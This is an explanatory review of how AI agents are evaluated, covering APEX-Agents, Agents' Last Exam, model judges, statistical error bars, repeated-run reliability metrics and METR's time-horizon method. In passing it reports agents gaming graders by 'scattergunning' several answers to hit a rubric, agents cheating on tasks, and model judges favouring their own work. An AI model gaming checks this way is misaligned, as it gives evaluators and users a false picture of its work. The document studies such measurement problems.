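Each task has a rubric of one to ten statements, about four on average, that are either true or false of the agent's work. A run passes only if all of them are true. A language model grades each statement separately. It receives the task, the agent's final answer and a log of what the agent changed, but not the transcript, so it can't penalise an agent for reaching the right answer by a bad method. Mercor uses one judge rather than a vote among several, and relies on having compared that judge's decisions with those of experts beforehand.

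These rubrics checked only whether the correct information was present, so an unsure agent could give several answers and pass if one was right. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and report that they noticed it in early July. A banker choosing between the mean and the median for a valuation would normally pick one rather than send both.

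For version 1.1, released in September, Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession and added any missing information to the files, so each task now has one correct answer. A new judge gives no credit for hedged statements, and Mercor warns the agents about this in their instructions. Some older models still lost over 20% to the new penalty, while the newest generally lost nothing.

In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 24.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached 49.6% on the original version, according to Mercor. Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.1 at its release with 68.6%, and by late November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%. Fable 5.2 scored 80.1%, but both scores have margins of error of more than four points, so their order could be due to chance. The rise since January is only partly due to better models, because Bennett and colleagues found that the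 clearer tasks raised scores overall.

The scores also call for caution because Mercor, which sets the test, sells more than 50,000 expert-written tasks that developers can use for training. Outsiders' scores may differ from the leaderboard because of the setup. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) left each model at its default reasoning effort and used tools from June, while Mercor uses maximum effort and the latest tools.

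### Choosing professional work that a script can grade

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, is designed to avoid judgement in grading almost entirely. More than 250 experts contributed to it, many by supplying past projects that had taken days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from brain imaging to manufacturing. Only 150 are public, 1,017 are private, and 323 were still awaiting a final check when the paper came out.

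Scripts grade most of the tasks by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. The script usually checks a minimum requirement first. For example, an agent that programs a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise the script measures how closely the resulting surface matches the reference. A task counts as passed only if the agent gets full credit. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, need a model as judge, but the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program turns the answers into a score.

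Limiting a benchmark to tasks that can be graded cheaply and consistently can exclude important parts of a job. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nothing in it can be checked objectively. They would accept a task that asks the agent to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the maps and characters. The benchmark therefore leaves out inventing the game, which is a large part of a designer's job.

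In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest pass rate, 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest, where no agent exceeded 2.6%. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The benchmark has 122 tasks, so first and fourth place are only four tasks apart.

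Scores have risen since June partly because the tasks changed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on an older set of 147 tasks, 5 and 8 points below their respective scores on the new set. The strict pass rule also leaves out a lot of partial success. Carbon's average score, including partial credit, was 77.4%, so it earned about 58% of the credit on the tasks it failed.

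| Benchmark | Typical work | Who grades it | Rule for passing | First top score | Newest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One request, about 7 hours | Experts in the same occupation | As good as a professional's product, or better | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project, about 29 hours | Three trained evaluators | A majority says a client would accept it | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025) | 15.8%, Fable 5 (July 2026) |
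| APEX-Agents | A question about project files, 1 to 2 hours | A language model | Every statement in the rubric is true | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash (January 2026) | 84.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026, version 1.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A finished project, often days or weeks | Mostly scripts | Full credit | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex (June 2026) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026, version 1.1) |

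A perfect score on any of these benchmarks would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the first three for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these three to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, excludes tutoring and project management because they require contact with clients or colleagues.

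### How well model judges agree with experts

OpenAI recommends using experts to grade GDPval, but they are expensive, so it also built a grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, it gave each pair of graders 1 point for making the same choice, 0 for choosing opposite winners, and half a point if only one called a tie. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the model and experts, and 70.8% between experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so even the experts agree only moderately.

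The first APEX-Agents judge appeared to do much better, matching experts on 98.5% of 747 decisions about rubric statements. The experts had marked 71.6% of these as failed, so a judge that failed everything would have matched them that often. The high figure is still believable, because checking whether a message contains the right ratio is easier than deciding which of two presentations is better.

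The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of true statements. Every statement has to pass for a run to pass, so on a task with four statements the judge will reject about 7% of completely correct runs if its errors are independent (1 − 0.981⁴).

The judge in version 1.1 wrongly fails 8.0% of the statements it should pass, compared with 5.3% for a simpler grader. Bennett and colleagues accept this because the new judge is far better at detecting scattergunning and more accurate overall than the average of three human graders. On tasks with four statements, independent errors at the 8.0% rate would make the judge reject about 28% of correct runs, so even a perfect agent would score only about 72%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2%, so if the tasks still have about four statements each, the judge's errors must either cluster in a few tasks or be rarer than they were in Mercor's test sample.

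An automated judge worked less well for the Center for AI Safety. The judge was an agent that opened both products in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, in line with human evaluators, and then tried it on new models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people.

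The judge accepted at most about 3% of the older models' bad work but at least 11% of the new models', so correcting the new models' scores with the older models' error rate would not have worked.

The likely reason is that the judge can't use professional software well enough to find less obvious faults. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. The judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, so it can help track relative progress.

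Model judges may also favour their own work. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the first model to lead the rankings. Vidgen and colleagues withheld the transcripts from the judge to reduce the risk of bias, and found only one statement among 84 that it had wrongly passed in its own work. The sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. Version 1.1 uses a DeepSeek model as the judge, so the same risk could now apply to DeepSeek models instead of Gemini.

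Whichever remedy is used, human evaluators need to grade a sample of each new model's work before anyone relies on the judge's figure for the share that is acceptable.

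## Success rates, repeated runs and reliability

Even with a perfect grader, a success rate is an estimate, because the agent attempts a limited number of tasks and might solve a different subset of them if run again.

### The error bar on a success rate

If an agent attempts *n* tasks once each and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error of its success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks has a margin of 9 points either way. At the same success rate on 500 tasks, the margin is 4 points. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9% on the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, with a margin of almost 9 points, which is well over twice its lead on the fourth-place model.

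The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on real benchmarks the standard error could more than triple when the calculation accounted for groups of related questions. Many agent benchmarks have such groups. In the original APEX-Agents, for example, about 15 tasks share each world, so an agent that misreads one world's files may fail several tasks.

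The formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for fewer than a few hundred tasks. The problem is clearest at a perfect score, where the formula gives a margin of error of zero. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues instead used Wilson intervals, which give the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the observed result. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version of CORE-Bench, which gives an interval of 91 to 100%. For the agents that missed one task, the interval is 86.8 to 99.5%.

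When two agents attempt the same tasks, a tester can learn more by comparing their results task by task than by comparing their totals. Suppose one agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and the other solves 78. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of 12 points, so it could easily be chance. But if the agents had different results on only ten tasks, and the second agent solved nine of those and the first solved one, the margin shrinks to 6 points and the second agent is probably better. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this kind of paired test to repeated runs, counting the tasks that an agent starts or stops solving consistently when the setup changes.

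Leaderboards make many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look meaningful by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for significance tests, reanalysed a public comparison of models and corrected for this. It found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Two agents can both average 75% in different ways. An erratic agent has a 75% chance of solving each task, while a steady agent always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each attempts 100 tasks once, both scores have a margin of error of 8.5 points.

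Running every task four times halves the erratic agent's margin to 4.2 points, but does nothing for the steady agent, whose repeat runs only confirm the first. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general rule. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / *N*) / *M*

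The variance between tasks measures how much the agent's true chance of success differs from task to task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

This margin describes how well the score predicts performance on other tasks of the same kind. A buyer who only wants to know how the steady agent does on these 100 tasks can get the exact answer from a single run.

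A common mistake is to count repeated runs as if they were new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

Run-to-run variation can still be large enough to mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of several setups, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup, and several setups had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single scores from the same unchanged agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain based on one run of each version is weak evidence of improvement.

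Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, did not make the results repeatable. Small rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change a token, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at zero temperature, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its normal temperature.

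The harness affects how models rank, and adding more tasks or runs will not remove that effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how dependable the rankings on nine benchmarks are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for particular model-and-harness pairs, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone, because a model that leads in one harness may trail in another. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness. In the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4 scored 84.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 82.1%, a difference of one task, although GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting there.

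### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The average success rate cannot tell the erratic agent from the steady one, but two other measures can. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a tester has run the task *n* times and seen *c* successes, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

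pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Five runs with three successes contain ten possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of the pairs and both failed in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The tester calculates this for each task and then averages over the tasks. Simply squaring the observed 60% would give a pass^2 of 36%, which is too high on average because it allows one lucky run to count as both members of a pair.

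Over four runs, the two agents from before look very different:

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 32% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 99.6% | 75% |

Which agent is better depends on whether someone can pick out a good result from several attempts. A programmer with thorough tests could ask the erratic agent for four patches and keep one that passes. The steady agent is better for an airline issuing refunds, because the airline can't issue the same refund four times and keep the best attempt. But this holds only if staff take over the cases the steady agent always gets wrong. Otherwise both agents get a quarter of the refunds wrong, even though the steady agent has a higher pass^4.

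Real agents fall between two extremes: having the same chance of success on every task, and always solving some tasks while always failing the rest. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). With the same chance of success on every task, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Most of the tasks were therefore either fairly easy or close to impossible for it.

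METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If it did so here, GPT-5's pass^6 was about 33% and its pass@6 about 67%. An agent that fails a task six times may still be able to do it, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each run would fail all six about a quarter of the time.

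The two measures can also show how a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across all the tasks, however, the two versions' pass@5 did not differ significantly, and their pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

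### How Princeton measures reliability

Repeated runs under identical conditions test only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to cover all four parts.

| Part | Test | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of each task | Agreement in outcome, in types of action, in order of actions, and in resources used |
| Predictability | A request for the agent's confidence, from 0 to 100, after each run | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
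| Robustness | Runs with reworded requests, changed data formats or failing tools | Success rate in each condition divided by the normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Safety | A language model's review of the transcripts | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of the violations |

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover today's leading models. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after faulty ones were removed. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

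According to Princeton University, accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

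The first version of the study used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page sets out:

1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *s*² is the variance of the results over *K* runs, with *K* − 1 as the divisor. For pass-or-fail results, this variance equals *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1). The fraction is therefore 1.25 for any five runs that include both passes and failures. The formula gave −0.25 for such runs, which the software raised to 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five and one that succeeded three times both scored 0.

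Princeton attributes the mistake to dividing by *K* − 1 instead of *K*. That change alone would have turned −0.25 into 0, and every mixed task would still have scored zero. The correction works because the new formula also divides the variance by 0.25, the maximum for any pass-or-fail task, instead of by the value for that task's own success rate. This gives 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)².

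With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 instead of the 0 it should score, because five runs can't split evenly. The 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. Repeated failure also counts as consistent, so the least accurate agent, which succeeds in 16.7% of runs, scores 0.80, almost the same as one that succeeds in 79.1%.

Successful runs of the same task tended to use similar types of action but in different orders. Rabanser and colleagues note that this makes an agent harder to audit for compliance. In the refund example, an auditor would have to check in every run whether the approval came before the payment.

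**Robustness.** Rewording the tasks lowered success rates more than technical problems did. The rewordings imitated how people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. On reworded tasks, agents kept between 76 and 96% of their normal success rate, with larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. A customer-service agent in τ-bench has few possible actions, so it may recover from a slight misreading, but on GAIA's open questions the same misreading can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing.

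Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but that test looks mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before returning an error. If the actual software works the same way, the agent gets an error on only about one call in 50.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. One agent on Princeton's tracker committed violations in 6% of tasks, with an average severity slightly above the middle of the scale, and still scored 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

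### Calibration and discrimination

An airline could let its agent pay most refunds without review if the agent's stated confidence showed which ones to check. Calibration is how well that confidence matches the agent's success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the runs into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its success rate.

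Discrimination is how well an agent's stated confidence separates successes from failures. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means the success had the higher confidence in every pair, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose the refund agent gets 750 of 1,000 refunds right and states 75% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its confidence to tell which 250 refunds are wrong. Another agent might state 30% confidence for each correct refund and 20% for each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but if the airline automatically paid only refunds with confidence above 80%, staff would have to review every refund. The airline could set a better threshold, but only after checking enough refunds to learn how often the agent is right at each confidence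 level.

An agent is far more useful if its stated confidence matches how often it is right and also separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. Suppose an airline's agent decides 1,000 refunds. It states 95% confidence for 700, of which 665 are right, and about 28% for the other 300, of which 85 are right. If the airline pays the first group automatically and staff correct the second, wrong refunds fall from 250 to 35, and staff check only 300 cases.

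Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but progress in discrimination has been uneven. On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident. For most of them, leaving out their lowest-confidence tasks did not raise the success rate on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Nadgir and colleagues found agents that were underconfident instead. They ran five OpenAI models in the Codex harness on the corrected CORE-Bench. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling successes from failures. The comparison with chance is imprecise because there were so few failures. Stated confidence varied with the number of errors from the agent's command-line tools, which was unrelated to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

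The wording of the request may contribute to this. Princeton's request for τ-bench first asks the agent to consider whether it "encountered any errors or failures". A review of the study's first version on PREreview, a preprint review site, objects that the wording can influence a model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people who use commercial models usually can't see the internal probabilities that might give a better estimate, and that having a second model judge each transcript takes time and money.

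Bad answer keys distort these measures too. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration on τ-bench improved noticeably when the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

### Combining the metrics into one score

The combined reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and it uses eight of the study's twelve metrics. It leaves out the two safety metrics, as well as calibration and discrimination, which the Brier score is meant to cover. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

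The Brier score makes up a third of the combined score, three times the weight of outcome consistency, and it also rewards accuracy. The agent with the highest combined score succeeds in 74.6% of runs and has a Brier score of 0.84. An equally accurate agent that reported 74.6% confidence on every run would have a Brier score of 0.81, even though its confidence would give no information about which runs had failed.

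A reviewer on PREreview objects to the equal weights because a bank should care more about harmful violations than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priority. In the tracker, the agent with the lowest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.55, ranks seventh overall because it has the highest robustness. That rank would mislead an airline that wants an agent to treat identical refund requests alike.

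The reviewer also suspects that some metrics measure overlapping qualities, which the total would then count more than once. Rabanser and colleagues took some precautions, such as averaging the two metrics for the agent's actions before adding them to the rest. They describe the equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application. Some users may want to leave a metric out, such as consistency for a brainstorming assistant that should produce different ideas each time.

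Apart from the weights, the finding that reliability has risen less than accuracy depends partly on the scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7 to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75 no matter how often it succeeds, and most robustness scores have little room left to rise. A small gain in reliability could therefore be a substantial improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed no reliability gain over their predecessors on GAIA, which is better evidence because the comparison is on the same scale.

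A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable without separate work as their accuracy improves. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and Nadgir and colleagues found in a small sample that more accurate agents were more consistent. At success rates around 93%, though, the formula makes that likely, since few tasks can have mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection in principle, but estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999% before its reliability stopped mattering. They acknowledge that a linear extrapolation of their first results would bring agents to perfect reliability within three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99%.

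## Measuring task difficulty by human working time

A success rate describes an agent's results on one set of tasks and doesn't carry over to another. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84% on APEX-Agents and 46% on Agents' Last Exam, and a manager can't tell from either score how large a job the model could take on. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it, a unit that comes from outside the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the resulting score, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will have a 50% success rate.

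### Fitting a curve to human times

In early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one unusually slow person. If three engineers take one, three and nine hours, the task is rated at three hours, while the ordinary average would be 4.3 hours.

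*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempt a typical task. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated, using keyword searches and language models to flag them and human reviewers to decide. For each model it then fits the curve

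*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). With natural logarithms this is the same as *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The software picks the *h* and β under which the agent's actual successes and failures would have been most probable.

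Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, the tasks and the attempts.

The task length for any other success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), which is *h*(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. An agent with *h* = 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β = 1, but about 1.2 hours if β = 0.6.

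| Human time for the task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 33% |

The right-hand column is close to a real case. In March 2026, METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. By this fit, the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person a little over an hour, but only half the time on tasks that take about a day and a half of work.

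### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many employers would care more about the horizon at a 99% success rate than at 50% or 80%. In the example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes if β = 1 and about 20 seconds if β = 0.6. The two curves have the same horizon at 50%, but their horizons differ by a factor of 2.5 at 80% and 21 at 99%. A small error in the slope would make the 99% estimate very inaccurate, so METR would have to measure success near 99% directly instead of extrapolating.

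Measuring a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent tasks by the usual formula for a margin of error, and METR has 228 of all lengths. The extra tasks would also have to be very short, and METR considers such tasks harder to design and harder to time reliably.

Faulty tasks would also distort results more at a 99% threshold. If a broken grader rejects correct work on one task in 50, even a perfect agent scores 98% and misses the threshold at every task length. People wouldn't do much better, since research on human reliability suggests that they fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks.

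METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but the length of the 99% horizon is still unknown. The Princeton researchers want 99.9% reliability or better for high-stakes work without supervision, and the time horizon gives little guidance at that level.

### What a horizon does not mean

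A 12-hour horizon refers to a human expert's working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

A developer can't lengthen an agent's time horizon by combining many small jobs into one task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

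METR's times also come from contractors who have never seen the project before. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks their times probably overstate how long a professional needs for equivalent work in their own job. For example, a repair might take a contractor eight hours, mostly spent reading unfamiliar code, but take the project's maintainer one hour. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing what is one hour's work for the maintainer.

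The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, many of which the agent either always or never solves. A second attempt at a failed task may therefore fail more than half the time.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

On METR's first suite of 170 tasks, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 56 minutes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for this result took contractors eight hours or less. The suite was therefore bound to run out of hard tasks as models improved.

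METR revised its task suite in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring was wrong, or agents could easily cheat on it. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

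| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

After METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this had relatively little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and concedes that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

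The next jump came within weeks, when Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

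An interval that wide is to be expected when a suite has too few hard tasks. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five it never solved provide little evidence about where its limit lay.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the strongest models.

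Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) then presented a new version, with more open-ended and much longer tasks, on 20 November. The longest horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 10 in a year. A doubling time of three months would multiply it by 16, and one of five months by about 5, so a small error in the doubling time greatly changes a forecast for late 2027.

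Faisal also takes the current level from The Information, which reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This presumably refers to the 50% horizon. It roughly matches the trend, since doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI published Astra's first scores. But the 12-hour estimate comes from the old suite and has a very wide interval, so the match is only weak confirmation.

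METR uses an exponential curve because it fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the data would change the predicted ceiling enormously.

### How the curve and a few tasks move the result

An agent's 50% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at short tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

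The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the whole curve has to flatten to fit those failures. A flatter curve crosses 80% at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones, and the suite had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the fit for long tasks. When METR removed the failures on easy tasks, the curve steepened from a β of about 0.6 to nearly 1, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

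Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which flattened the curves. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The note tests eleven alternatives to the standard fit, from curves that allow for careless failures to a plain rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model, one of the simplest methods, best predicted results on task families not used in the fit.

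A handful of tasks can affect a model's time horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was 5 to 10% in either direction. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to the influence of a few tasks, because RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at those.

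### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's length as exact, but people's working times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because an overestimated task is more likely to end up among the longest. This would inflate the measured horizons of the best models. METR tested the effect by capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

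METR also tried a less direct method, adding more noise to the task times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating backwards to a suite without noise. This reduced the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR doesn't put much weight on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
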